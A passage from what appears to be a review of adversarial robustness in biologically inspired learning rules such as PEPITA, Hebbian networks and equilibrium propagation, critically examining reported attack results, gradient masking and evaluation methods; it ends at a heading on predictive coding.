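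Selecting networks by their accuracy under one attack makes this problem worse. Some learning rates may produce robust networks, while others produce networks on which the attack fails even though they aren't robust. Accuracy under that attack doesn't distinguish between the two. Because gradient masking can produce a nearly perfect score, picking the highest score tends to select networks with masked gradients.

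### How a confident network could stop the attack

One possible cause is a gradient too small for the computer to store, but nobody has tested whether this happened in these networks.

If the network scores the correct class higher than the next class by a gap g, and the remaining classes can be ignored, the probability of the wrong class is about q = e⁻ᵍ. The squared-error loss, ½Σ(p − y)², is then q², and its gradient with respect to either score has a size of about 2q², or 2e⁻²ᵍ.

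With a gap of 6, the gradient is about 0.00001, which causes no difficulty because FGSM and PGD use only its sign. Multiplying all the output weights by ten leaves the network's decisions and adversarial examples unchanged but raises the gap to 60. The gradient is then of the order of e⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero and the attack does not change the image. The same happens with any gap above about 52. Brendel and Bethge found the same kind of numerical failure in the saturated networks of Nayebi and Ganguli, though there it arose in the hidden units.

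Several details of the experiments fit this account. Dellaferrera and Kreiman compared the final weights of networks trained by the two rules on MNIST. PEPITA's output weights spread over a much wider range and included a few very large ones, which produce large gaps between scores.

The account could also explain why PEPITA tolerated the high learning rates and backpropagation did not. With softmax and squared error, backpropagation's gradient nearly vanishes whether the network is confidently right or confidently wrong. A high learning rate can push the scores far apart early in training. A backpropagation network may then be unable to correct its mistakes, which would leave its accuracy at chance, as on CIFAR-10. PEPITA's output rule uses the error e without the slope of the softmax. A confidently wrong answer still gives an error close to 1, so the network keeps learning even when its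 scores are far apart.

The results after FGSM training also fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, PEPITA had 41.22% accuracy both on clean images and under FGSM, as it would if the attack had left most images unchanged. Accuracy under PGD was slightly lower, at 41.00%. PGD's usual random start would add noise even if the gradient were zero, and that noise alone could cause a drop of this size.

Whether the gradient vanished depends on the attack's loss function, which Farinha and colleagues do not state. They ran their attacks with advertorch, a public library. Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, ask users to report the loss function, budget, number of steps, step size and whether the attack starts at random, but Farinha and colleagues report only the budget, steps and step size. In the library's code, as published by RBC Borealis, FGSM uses cross-entropy by default, and the loss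 expects a network's raw scores as input. If the attack applied cross-entropy to the softmax probabilities instead, the gradient would shrink in proportion to e⁻ᵍ, and the gap would have to exceed about 100 before the gradient became zero. With cross-entropy on the raw scores, a gap of 60 would still leave a gradient large enough for the computer to store, so the vanishing-gradient explanation would fail at that gap.

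In an earlier version of the paper, *Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Training* (2023), Farinha and colleagues tried to explain the robustness by adding random noise to backpropagation's error signals. They found that no amount of noise made the networks more robust, and inferred that PEPITA's feedback carries something more useful than noise. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't test whether the robustness is real, because noise in the hidden error signals would not necessarily produce the large score gaps that could disable the attack. The latest version omits the experiment and proposes a more specific one, in which the noise would bring backpropagation's gradients closer to PEPITA's.

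### The missing tests

A few quick tests could settle this. The simplest is to count how many attacked images differ from the originals by more than the random start, and to print the gaps between the scores. Both would show a vanished gradient. Another is to repeat PGD with a loss computed on the raw scores, such as the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct one, because its gradient does not shrink as the gap grows. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack, as Croce and Hein did, has a similar effect.

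Attacks that avoid the network's gradients would also help. Farinha and colleagues used the advertorch library, which includes several, according to its documentation. One is SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs, and two others change single pixels or small groups of them. SPSA would need raw scores too, because differences between rounded probabilities can also be zero. Square Attack would be another good choice. Transfer attacks would be easier still, since the backpropagation networks needed to generate the adversarial examples already exist.

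Testing with a larger budget would check whether the attack works. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can make all images identical, so accuracy well above 10% on CIFAR-10 would show that PGD was failing. CIFAR-10 also needs a test at the smaller budget of 8/255, because only results at that budget can be compared with those of other defences.

Farinha and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only FGSM and PGD and that other white-box and black-box attacks deserve study. Until someone runs those attacks, the last row of the first robustness table is weak evidence. The near-zero results for networks selected on clean images are much stronger evidence, because even a flawed attack has found real adversarial examples when it succeeds.

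### Deeper PEPITA networks

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the robustness results. Later work on PEPITA has focused on accuracy and depth, and the networks remain small. Srinivasan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with up to three hidden layers without losing accuracy. They reached five layers by normalising the activities, but accuracy fell as they added more. As-Saquib and colleagues describe PEPITA as hard to scale beyond two hidden layers.

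Srinivasan and colleagues also improved the feedback with weight mirroring, which gradually aligns the feedback weights with the forward weights. In networks with one hidden layer, mirroring and normalisation together raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.45% to 53.80%, compared with 57.60% for backpropagation. Researchers could use mirroring to test the hypothesis of Farinha and colleagues, who attribute the robustness to a feedback pathway separate from the forward weights. If they are right, mirroring should make PEPITA networks less robust as it makes them more accurate.

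PEPITA's low clean accuracy would limit what it could achieve even if its robustness were real. The most accurate of these PEPITA networks on CIFAR-10, the convolutional one, classifies only 56.33% of clean images correctly. The network selected under PGD has a reported robust accuracy of 41.73%, about the same as free adversarial training reaches under AutoAttack. But its clean accuracy is less than half that of free adversarial training, and it was tested against only one iterative attack, which may not have worked.

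As-Saquib and colleagues have since proposed a related rule, forward target propagation, which applies the feedback at the first hidden layer instead of the image. They report that it is more robust than backpropagation to low numerical precision and to noise in the weights, both of which matter for analog chips. They do not claim that it is more robust to adversarial examples.

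## Hebbian learning with competing neurons

Unlike feedback alignment and PEPITA, Hebbian learning does not carry an error signal from the output to the hidden layers. Each hidden weight changes according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, and the hidden layer learns without labels. This answers more of the biological objections to backpropagation than random feedback does, because the hidden layers need no weight transport, signed errors or backward phase. It also rules out the mistake behind the early claims for feedback alignment, which was to compute the attacker's gradient through the random feedback weights, because Hebbian learning has no such weights.

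### Two rules for competing neurons

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. In the simplest version, the weight from input xᵢ to a neuron with activity y changes by η · y · xᵢ. With this rule alone, the weights grow without limit, and the neurons in a layer tend to learn the same pattern. Oja's rule of 1982 adds a decay term that holds each neuron's weight vector at length 1:

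Δwᵢ = η · y · (xᵢ − y wᵢ)

Competition makes the neurons learn different patterns. In a winner-take-all arrangement, neurons inhibit one another, so only those that respond most strongly to an image stay active, and they learn the most from it. *SoftHebb* (Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues, 2021) points out that such inhibition is common in the upper layers of the cerebral cortex.

Krotov and Hopfield combined decay and competition in *Unsupervised learning by competing hidden units* (2019). Their rule derives from the Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro theory, a refinement of Hebb's, as *Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs* (2025) explains. In its simplest form, the weight from input i to neuron k changes by

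Δwᵢₖ = η · g(hₖ) · (xᵢ − hₖ wᵢₖ)

Here hₖ is the neuron's total weighted input. The function g is 1 for the neuron with the largest input, −δ for one runner-up of a chosen rank, and 0 for the rest. The winner's weights therefore move towards the image, and the runner-up's move away from it. The neurons compete only during training. Afterwards, each neuron outputs a power of its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise, and a linear output layer learns the classes from labels by backpropagation.

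SoftHebb, the rule of Moraitis and colleagues, gives every neuron a share of the win instead of choosing one winner. Both the image and each neuron's weight vector have length 1, so the weighted input uₖ measures how similar they are. The shares come from a softmax with base b:

yₖ = b^uₖ / Σₗ b^uₗ  and  Δwᵢₖ = η · yₖ · (xᵢ − uₖ wᵢₖ)

Each neuron also has a learned bias, left out here, that reflects how common its pattern is.

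For example, two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) receive a two-pixel image, x = (0.8, 0.6). Their weighted inputs are 0.8 and 0.6. With b = 1,000, the value Moraitis and colleagues used for their main MNIST network, their shares are about 0.8 and 0.2. If the learning rate is 0.1, the winner's weights change by 0.1 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.8 × 1, 0.6 − 0.8 × 0) = (0, 0.048). The other neuron's weights change by 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.6 × 0, 0.6 − 0.6 × 1) = (0.016, 0). Both neurons' weights move towards the image, and the winner's move three times as far.

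The Krotov–Hopfield rule would have changed the winner's weights by the full (0, 0.06). With δ = 0.4 and the second neuron as runner-up, it would also have changed that neuron's weights by (−0.032, 0), away from the image.

Moraitis and colleagues prove that SoftHebb's weights settle when each neuron's weight vector is a prototype, meaning the average of one cluster of images, scaled to length 1. The proof assumes that the number of clusters is known and that pixels vary independently within a cluster. On MNIST, a cluster might be the 4s in one style of handwriting, and the neuron's weights, drawn as an image, would look like a blurred 4.

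In a network with one hidden layer, a Hebbian update takes about as much computation as a backpropagation update, because both need a forward pass and update the same number of weights. So any robustness the rule provides would again require almost no extra computation.

### Why prototypes might resist attacks

Suppose the two neurons in the example, with their original weights, stand for two classes. To change the answer, an attacker has to lower the first pixel and raise the second. At ε = 0.1 the image becomes (0.7, 0.7), halfway between the two prototypes, and a slightly larger change moves it into the other class. On a real digit, the same attack removes ink where the first prototype has it and adds ink where the second does. A successful perturbation therefore has to make the image look more like another class. An ordinary network doesn't have this restriction, and its weights can respond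 to fine patterns that mean nothing to a person.

Krotov and Hopfield had already made a similar argument in *Dense associative memory is robust to adversarial inputs* (2017). A dense associative memory classifies an input by comparing it with stored patterns, and it responds much more strongly to one close match than to several loose ones.

The argument concerns what a successful perturbation looks like, not how large it must be. If two prototypes are nearly the same, a small change is enough to move an image from one to the other. Handwritten digits form fairly distinct clusters in pixel space, but photographs do not. Averaging many photographs of cats produces a blur, as does averaging many photographs of dogs. Moraitis and colleagues accept this limit. Their fully connected layer reached only 50.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they expect more complex images to need several layers.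 Later researchers built such networks and trained them on ImageNet, but accuracy was low.

Some of the benefit may also come from the architecture. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* studies networks whose neurons inhibit one another both during learning and when processing an image. This inhibition bends each neuron's response so that adversarial perturbations align better with meaningful features of the data, and the networks were more robust than those without it. SoftHebb's softmax is also active when the trained network classifies an image, so an experiment with SoftHebb tests the learning rule and the competitive architecture together.

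### SoftHebb against a backpropagation network

Moraitis and colleagues trained 2,000 SoftHebb neurons on MNIST for 100 epochs, froze them, and trained a linear output layer for another 100. For comparison, they trained a network of the same size entirely by backpropagation. They attacked both with PGD, using 200 steps and five random restarts per image. They had checked that more steps did not strengthen the attack and had searched for a good step size.

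The backpropagation network's accuracy fell to about 50% at ε = 16/255 (0.06). SoftHebb's accuracy fell that far only at ε = 64/255 (0.25), where the backpropagation network classified nothing correctly. Moraitis and colleagues report a similar advantage on Fashion-MNIST, where even very small perturbations made the backpropagation network less accurate than SoftHebb.

This attack used the right gradient, because SoftHebb's softmax is smooth and the attacker worked with the actual forward weights. The hidden layer is also unlikely to suffer from the numerical failure that protected Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. Because uₖ always lies between −1 and 1, the outputs of two neurons with equal biases can differ by a factor of at most a million, which a computer handles easily. In one example, the attack made a 4 look like a 0, as the prototype argument predicts. An uninformative gradient would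 be unlikely to produce that change. But Moraitis and colleagues did not run a transfer attack or a gradient-free attack, and they did not ask people to label the attacked images.

SoftHebb had slightly lower clean accuracy than backpropagation, with 97.80% versus 98.65% on MNIST and 87.46% versus 90.55% on Fashion-MNIST. The gap of under one percentage point on MNIST could hardly explain a fourfold difference in attack budget, although a less accurate classifier can lose less accuracy under attack simply because it responds less sharply to its input.

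One control experiment makes that explanation even less likely. Moraitis and colleagues trained another network by backpropagation, this time with a softmax in the hidden layer. It was less accurate than SoftHebb on both datasets, at 94.38% and 75.90%, and still less robust. They conclude that SoftHebb's robustness comes from its learned weights, not the softmax.

A second control complicates this conclusion. K-means, a standard clustering method, also represents each cluster by its average, so its weights should resemble SoftHebb's. With 100 hidden neurons, the two had almost the same clean accuracy on MNIST (90.61% for K-means and 91.06% for SoftHebb), but SoftHebb was more robust, which suggests that prototypes alone are not enough. However, the K-means network used rectified linear units, because its clean accuracy with a softmax was only 53.64%. Robustness may therefore require both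 prototypes and soft competition, in which case the learning rule explains only part of it.

About 50% accuracy at ε = 0.25 is a real improvement over an ordinary network, but adversarial training appears to do much better. Farinha and colleagues trained a backpropagation network with half as many hidden neurons on PGD examples, and it kept 89.93% accuracy at ε = 0.3, though the doubts about their attack apply to this figure too.

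### Smoothness and lost accuracy

Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness*, tested the Krotov–Hopfield rule on CIFAR-10. They asked whether its robustness comes from smoothness, meaning that small changes in the image cause only small changes in the hidden layer. For a small perturbation p, the change in the hidden activities is at most about

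‖J‖ · ‖p‖

where the Jacobian J is the matrix of slopes of each hidden activity with respect to each pixel. Smaller slopes make a smoother network.

They compared the Krotov–Hopfield network with four networks of the same kind, each with one hidden layer, trained by backpropagation. One had no additional penalty, and another had an L2 penalty on the weights, which also limits the slopes indirectly. The third had a direct penalty on the Jacobian, and the fourth had a penalty on the spectrum of the hidden activities.

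The spectrum describes how the variation in a layer's activity is spread over different directions. If λₙ is the variance along the nth most variable direction, then in the visual cortex of mice

λₙ ≈ λ₁ · n^−α

with α close to 1. When the variance falls off more slowly than this, fine details of the image have a large influence and the representation is rough. When it falls off much faster, similar images become hard to tell apart. The theory behind these measurements treats the observed spectrum as a good balance between accuracy and robustness. Nassar, Sokol and Harris (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, had found that imposing such a spectrum on artificial networks made them more robust to adversarial attacks.

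Under random perturbations, FGSM and ten-step PGD, the Krotov–Hopfield network was the most robust of the five, followed by the networks with the L2 and Jacobian penalties. The network with the spectral penalty did about as badly as the one with no penalty under FGSM and PGD, and worse under random perturbations. PGD did more damage than FGSM, and FGSM more than random perturbations, as expected if the gradients were informative. But the PGD attack was weak, because it took ten steps of ε/10 and a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. Holzhausen and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar networks resisted black-box attacks, such as covering part of the image with a square, better than backpropagation networks did, which makes gradient masking less likely to explain the whole advantage.

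The main weakness of the comparison is that the networks differed in clean accuracy. The Krotov–Hopfield network was the least accurate of the five, and the network without a penalty was the most accurate. To put them on an equal footing, Holzhausen and colleagues tested each network only on images it had classified correctly, so every network started at 100%. But this relative measure can make a less accurate network look more robust. A network with 60% clean accuracy that keeps half of its correct answers under attack has a robust accuracy of 30%, the same as a network with 40% clean accuracy that keeps three quarters of them, yet the second looks far more robust on the relative scale. The images that a weak classifier gets right are also likely to be the easier ones, which lie farther from a decision boundary.

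The L2 penalty is a better comparison because its strength is adjustable. A stronger penalty would probably make the network trained with it less accurate and more robust, perhaps until it matched the Krotov–Hopfield network on both. The Krotov–Hopfield rule also limits the weights, by driving each neuron's weight vector towards a fixed size. At least part of its advantage may therefore come from ordinary weight control, which is just as easy to add to backpropagation. The Jacobian penalty improved robustness without much loss of accuracy, which is arguably the study's most useful result for anyone who wants a defence that takes little compute.

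Holzhausen and colleagues also found that the Krotov–Hopfield rule produces a power-law spectrum like the one in the mouse cortex, although it is not designed to. They obtained a clean power law after removing hidden neurons whose weights still looked like noise. In these shallow networks, penalties that made the hidden layer smoother improved robustness, but training a network to have a power-law spectrum made it no more robust than an ordinary one, contrary to what Nassar and colleagues had found. The power law may therefore be a by-product of the Krotov–Hopfield rule and not the reason for its robustness.

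### Whole images or partial patterns

A more recent study reached the opposite verdict on the Krotov–Hopfield rule. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, found that its accuracy dropped sharply under PGD. They proposed a different Hebbian rule for the hidden layers, in which the weight from input i to neuron j changes by

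Δwᵢⱼ = η · zⱼ · (xᵢ − Σₖ zₖ wᵢₖ)

where z stands for the neurons' activities. The sum runs over all neurons in the layer and amounts to their joint reconstruction of pixel i. Each neuron therefore learns only from the part of the image that the layer as a whole does not yet reproduce. The neurons divide the image between them, and each stores a partial pattern instead of a whole prototype. After every update the program sets negative weights to zero, and about 90% of the weights end up there.

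The output layer combines a similar Hebbian rule with weight perturbation, which makes small random changes to the weights and then adjusts them according to whether the loss rises or falls. This avoids backpropagation in the output layer too, but it is slow. With the same training time as the Krotov–Hopfield network, Inoue and colleagues' network reached only 88% accuracy, and it needed many more epochs to match backpropagation. The full rule is therefore not a low-compute replacement for adversarial training, whatever its robustness.

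Inoue and colleagues attacked the networks with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD. Under PGD, the accuracy of their own network stayed stable up to ε = 0.1 and then fell linearly. The backpropagation network's accuracy fell steeply under both attacks. The Krotov–Hopfield network's accuracy fell gradually under FGSM but steeply under PGD.

Inoue and colleagues give these results only as curves and do not name the dataset, though it is probably MNIST. If so, a budget of 0.1 is less than half of what researchers usually allow. All three networks were restricted to non-negative weights, which lowers backpropagation's clean accuracy on MNIST from 98.26% to 94.47%. Under the same restriction, the new rule reaches a similar 94.20% if backpropagation trains the output layer, but 90.77% with its own output layer. Inoue and colleagues do not specify which version they attacked.

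Inoue and colleagues also do not explain how they computed the gradient. Their networks normalise each hidden layer's activity, set negative values to zero and rescale the rest, and an attack that handled any of these steps incorrectly would be weaker than it should be. They report no transfer or gradient-free attack that could reveal such an error. They also call dendritic saturation, the idea behind Nayebi and Ganguli's networks, a stronger defence than their own, although Brendel and Bethge had already broken such networks in 2017.

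Sparsity is unlikely to be the cause of any real robustness, because the backpropagation network also had about 90% of its weights at zero. Inoue and colleagues instead credit the partial patterns. They argue that Krotov–Hopfield networks are fragile because each neuron memorises a complete image. This contradicts the prototype argument that whole images make a network robust.

The two studies of the Krotov–Hopfield rule differ in too many ways to settle the disagreement. Holzhausen and colleagues allowed negative weights, used CIFAR-10 and ran ten PGD steps, while Inoue and colleagues ran 40, probably on a different dataset. It would be sensible to start by testing the network of Holzhausen and colleagues against a stronger attack.

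### Competition in a deeper network

The networks discussed so far had few layers and, on CIFAR-10, low clean accuracy. Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow added Hebbian ideas to the much deeper VGG-16 in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*. They kept backpropagation as the learning rule but changed the objective and the architecture of the first six blocks of layers.

Each of these blocks adds a term to the training objective. At every position in the image, this term favors higher average activity in the most active 10% of filters and lower average activity in the rest. Cekic and colleagues call these two effects Hebbian and anti-Hebbian. The blocks also divide each activity by an average over the filters, so that strong responses suppress weak ones, and then set all but the strongest 20% of activities to zero. The added terms use activities that the forward pass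 already computes, so they should take little extra computation.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and AutoAttack had a budget of 2/255.

| Network in Cekic and colleagues' tests | Clean | Noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG-16 | 92.5 | 26.6 | 10.4 |
| All Hebbian components | 87.3 | 64.0 | 21.5 |
| Without the Hebbian objective | 89.7 | 50.4 | 8.8 |
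| With batch normalisation instead of division | 90.4 | 46.7 | 12.3 |
| Without the threshold | 89.9 | 37.5 | 3.7 |

The complete method doubled robust accuracy. This is the most credible of the Hebbian results, because Cekic and colleagues used AutoAttack and found that gradient-free attacks did no additional damage. The gradient-free attacks were an important check because a threshold can give an attacker uninformative gradients. The last three rows show that the Hebbian objective is not enough by itself. With either the objective or the threshold removed, the network did worse under AutoAttack than the standard one.

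The gain is small, though, and clean accuracy fell by 5.2 points. The attacks were also limited to perturbations of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Free adversarial training with two repeats per batch gave 91.45% clean accuracy and 33.92% under PGD at the full 8/255. That experiment used another network and a weaker set of attacks, but the difference in robustness is far too large for that to matter. At 87.3% clean accuracy, adversarial training provides much more robustness than the Hebbian method.

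The method did better on non-adversarial image corruptions, such as blur, fog and snow. In a workshop paper, *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks* (Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow, 2022), the Hebbian network averaged 67.7% accuracy over 16 kinds of corruption, compared with 63.1% for an adversarially trained VGG-16 and 53.0% for a standard one. Much of the advantage over adversarial training came from changes in contrast, where the Hebbian network scored 76.3% against 18.0%. The division step helps explain this, because multiplying all the inputs to a Hebbian block by the same number leaves its output unchanged. Adversarial training was still better against random noise.

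Robustness increased with the number of Hebbian blocks, while clean accuracy fell slightly with each one. Cekic and colleagues could not train a network with more than six blocks, so it is unclear how much more robustness the method could provide.

### An attack fitted to the competition

A network that picks a single winner while classifying is harder to attack with gradients, because a small change in the image usually doesn't change the winner. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva et al., 2026) examines this problem in a much older competitive network. Fuzzy ARTMAP learns from each image once and then discards it. It stores categories, each with a class label and the range of values that every pixel has taken in the images assigned to that category. To classify a new image, the network finds the category that fits best and returns its label.

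Cairns and colleagues left the network unchanged and modified the attack's loss. In the loss, they replaced the single winner with a softmax over how well each category fits, and added up the shares of all categories with the same label. This gives the attacker a smooth estimate of how close the network is to changing its answer. They ran 20 steps of PGD on this loss. They also made adversarial examples on an ordinary convolutional network and transferred them to Fuzzy ARTMAP.

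The table gives the results in per cent at ε = 0.30 for networks without adversarial training. The last two columns cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. USPS is another set of handwritten digits, and EMNIST-Letters contains handwritten letters.

| Dataset | Clean | Fitted white-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 92.3 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| MNIST | 94.9 | 31.7 | 85.8 |
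| Fashion-MNIST | 80.7 | 0.9 | 67.8 |
| EMNIST-Letters | 80.8 | 12.2 | 89.1 |

Under the transfer attack alone, Fuzzy ARTMAP would have appeared very robust on three of the four datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the fitted attack reduced accuracy from an apparent 67.8% to 0.9%.

The attacks on the other networks didn't necessarily fail in the same way. SoftHebb's competition is already smooth, and Krotov–Hopfield networks have no competition after training, so PGD can follow their gradients directly. But the result is evidence against the broader idea that competition between stored patterns protects a classifier. The difference between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST also fits the main limit of the prototype argument, since clothes such as shirts and coats overlap more in their pixels than most digits do.

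Adversarial training did not reliably help Fuzzy ARTMAP. When the program generated adversarial examples against the network's current state, accuracy under the fitted attack rose on USPS and Fashion-MNIST but fell on EMNIST-Letters and on MNIST, where it went from 31.7% to 21.1%. The best version also introduced larger perturbations gradually and learned only from examples that fooled the network. It outperformed the original network on all four datasets, reaching 45.8% on MNIST and 23.0% on Fashion-MNIST. When Cairns and colleagues instead generated all the examples in advance, against a network trained on clean images, the resulting MNIST network had 81.1% accuracy under the transfer attack but 0.0% under the fitted one.

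## Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding: networks that settle before they answer

The networks discussed so far go from image to label in a single pass. The cortex also uses feedback, which may be why people resist adversarial images when they have time to look, as Elsayed and colleagues suggested. Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding are learning rules for networks with feedback, whose activity settles over many steps. If a small perturbation faded as the activity settled, such a network could be robust without adversarial training. But settling takes computation and makes it harder to attack the network correctly.

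### Equilibrium propagation

Scellier and Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation in 2017. It applies to networks with an energy function, a single number that depends on the image, the weights and the current activity of every neuron. The activity changes so as to lower the energy, and stops at an equilibrium. For a network with one input x, one hidden neuron h and one output neuron o, a simple energy is

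E = ½h² + ½o² − w₁xh − w₂ho

At equilibrium, h = w₁x + w₂o and o = w₂h, so the hidden neuron receives signals from both the input and the output.

Training compares two equilibria. In the free phase, the network settles with only the image as input. If x = 1 and both weights are 0.5, it settles at h = 0.667 and o = 0.333. In the nudged phase, the program adds βC to the energy, where C measures the error and β is a small number. This pulls the output slightly towards the correct answer. With a target of 1, C = ½(o − 1)² and β = 0.1, the network settles at h = 0.706 and o = 0.412. Each weight then changes according to how much the product of the two activities it connects differs between the phases:

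Δw₁ = (η/β) · (x·h_nudged − x·h_free)  and  Δw₂ = (η/β) · (h·o_nudged − h·o_free)

The first weight rises by about 0.39η, while exact gradient descent would raise it by 0.44η. A symmetric version of the rule also nudges the output away from the target, with β = −0.1, and compares the two nudged states, which gives a closer value of 0.45η.

The rule is local, and both phases use the same kind of activity, so the network needs no separate channel for errors. But w₂ carries signals in both directions, so the weight transport problem remains.

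*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) points out that equilibrium propagation's updates become equal to those of backpropagation as β approaches zero. There is therefore little reason to expect it to find more robust weights than backpropagation would in the same network. The settling process is a more plausible source of robustness.

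### The first robustness tests

In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) ran the first such tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their network had four convolutional layers that settled together and a final layer that read out the class. They trained it with the symmetric rule and compared it with a similar network trained by backpropagation, adversarially trained versions of that network, and a small vision transformer. The results are averages over five training runs.

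The table gives accuracy in per cent. The PGD attacks limit the L2 norm of the perturbation, and Square Attack and AutoAttack limit the change to each pixel value.

| Network in Mansingh and colleagues' tests | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD, L2 0.49 | PGD, L2 1.00 | Square, 8/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | AutoAttack, 3/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 88 | 15 | 11 | 13 | 67 | 15 | 7 |
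| Adversarial training, L2 0.5 | 82 | 71 | 35 | 50 | 62 | 51 | 17 |
| Adversarial training, L2 1.0 | 74 | 72 | 52 | 55 | 56 | 51 | 26 |
| Vision transformer | 85 | 36 | 19 | 15 | 59 | 15 | 7 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 88 | 44 | 15 | 47 | 64 | 27 | 6 |

At small budgets, the equilibrium propagation network was clearly more robust than the ordinary one, with no loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Square Attack result is the most encouraging because that attack uses no gradients. The test covered only 600 images, but a gap of 47% to 13% is too large to be chance. At larger budgets, the stronger attacks removed most of the advantage, and under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, the network was no more accurate than the ordinary one.

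The equilibrium propagation network's corresponding AutoAttack figures for CIFAR-10 are unusable. The published table lists 86%, 63%, 44% and 15% at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. These are exactly the figures listed for PGD at four L2 sizes, so someone probably copied the row by mistake. The other four networks all did worse under AutoAttack at 8/255 than under PGD at L2 size 1.00, so the true figure at 8/255 is probably below 15%. Free adversarial training reaches about 41% at that budget, with 86% clean accuracy.

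The figures for one adversarially trained network are also inconsistent, with a listed clean accuracy of 74% but 78% under AutoAttack at 1/255. AutoAttack doesn't change images that the network already misclassifies, so it cannot raise accuracy. The clean and attacked figures must come from different images, models or settings.

Mansingh and colleagues conclude that their network is about as robust as adversarially trained ones. They base this partly on an average over all attacks and strengths, which on CIFAR-10 is 58% for equilibrium propagation, 60% and 61% for adversarial training, and 43% for the ordinary network. Good performance under weak attacks raises this average, but a real attacker would choose the strongest attack. The average also includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, which sets no fixed limit on the size of the change and instead balances that size against its effect. On CIFAR-10,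 the vision transformer did best under that attack, although it did badly under most of the others.

The network's advantage on ordinary image corruptions is more consistent. Mansingh and colleagues tested 19 kinds, including blur, noise and fog, each at five levels of severity. The equilibrium propagation network outperformed all the others on every kind except reduced contrast, and the adversarially trained networks did poorly on several. However, nobody designed these corruptions to fool the network, so resisting them is only weak evidence that it would resist an attacker.

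### Attacking a network while it settles

To attack a settling network correctly, an attacker has to account for every step, because the image feeds into each step and each step feeds into the next. Mansingh and colleagues ran the network for t steps, calculated the loss from its answer at that point, and backpropagated through those steps to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. PGD then changed the image, and the network settled again.

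They also varied t to check for gradient masking. A network close to equilibrium changes very little from one step to the next, so the gradient might vanish and weaken the attack as t grows. The attack instead became stronger and levelled off at 60 to 70 steps, which is good evidence against that kind of masking. But PGD took only 20 steps on the image and left the ordinary network with 11% accuracy at L2 size 1.00, so a stronger attack might well lower all the figures.

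Robustness tests on settling networks have been misleading before. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) studied networks that apply one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. These networks train by backpropagation, using a formula that computes the gradient from the equilibrium alone, without going back through the steps. One adversarially trained network had 78.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.97% under PGD at 8/255. When the attack instead computed the gradient through a few explicit steps, accuracy fell to 37.07%, and Square Attack reduced it to 5.95%. The network had stopped after eight steps, before reaching equilibrium, so the formula gave the wrong gradient.

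Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined the wider class of defences that do extra computation on each image they classify. Some clean the image first, and others adjust the network's activity or weights. All nine defences they tested were less robust than their designers had reported. The table shows five of them on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 except where stated. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the same network without the defence.

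| Defence | Time per prediction | Earlier figure | Croce and colleagues' figure | Without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity settles to a stable point | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Corrects the activity of each layer (2/255) | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Cleans the image using a self-supervised task | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Cleans the image using a generative model | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
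| Makes the network more confident in its answer | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

The designers of the second defence had reported 50%. Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they repeated the original type of attack, and 5.6% with an attack that accounted for the corrections. The fourth defence kept a third of the images correct, but each prediction took 176 times as long. Computation at test time can therefore provide some real robustness, though it may be slow. Four of the nine defences made an already robust network slightly worse.

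Iterative defences are hard to attack because they can combine randomness, long chains of computation and steps without a usable derivative, all of which can cause gradient masking. They also run slowly, which discourages researchers from using many attack steps or restarts.

Researchers often avoid the problem by attacking the network without its defence and transferring the resulting images to the defended network. This tests whether the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it. AutoAttack can weaken the test further because it returns the original image when it fails, so a transfer test on a robust network uses mostly clean images. For the settling defence in the first row, accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images was 60.9%, apparently seven points better than the undefended network. Accuracy was 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred images that maximised the loss, whether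 or not those images had fooled the undefended network.

They recommend attacking the complete defence. Where the gradient is unusable, the attacker can run the defence normally to get the answer but ignore the iterative part when computing the gradient. For the self-supervised cleaner, they averaged the gradients at the intermediate images, which pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong answer. They also recommend transfer attacks and two kinds of black-box attack, one using the network's scores and the other using only its final labels. Mansingh and colleagues meet part of this standard by computing gradients through the settling process and running Square Attack, but they report no transfer attacks from their other networks.

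### Predictive coding

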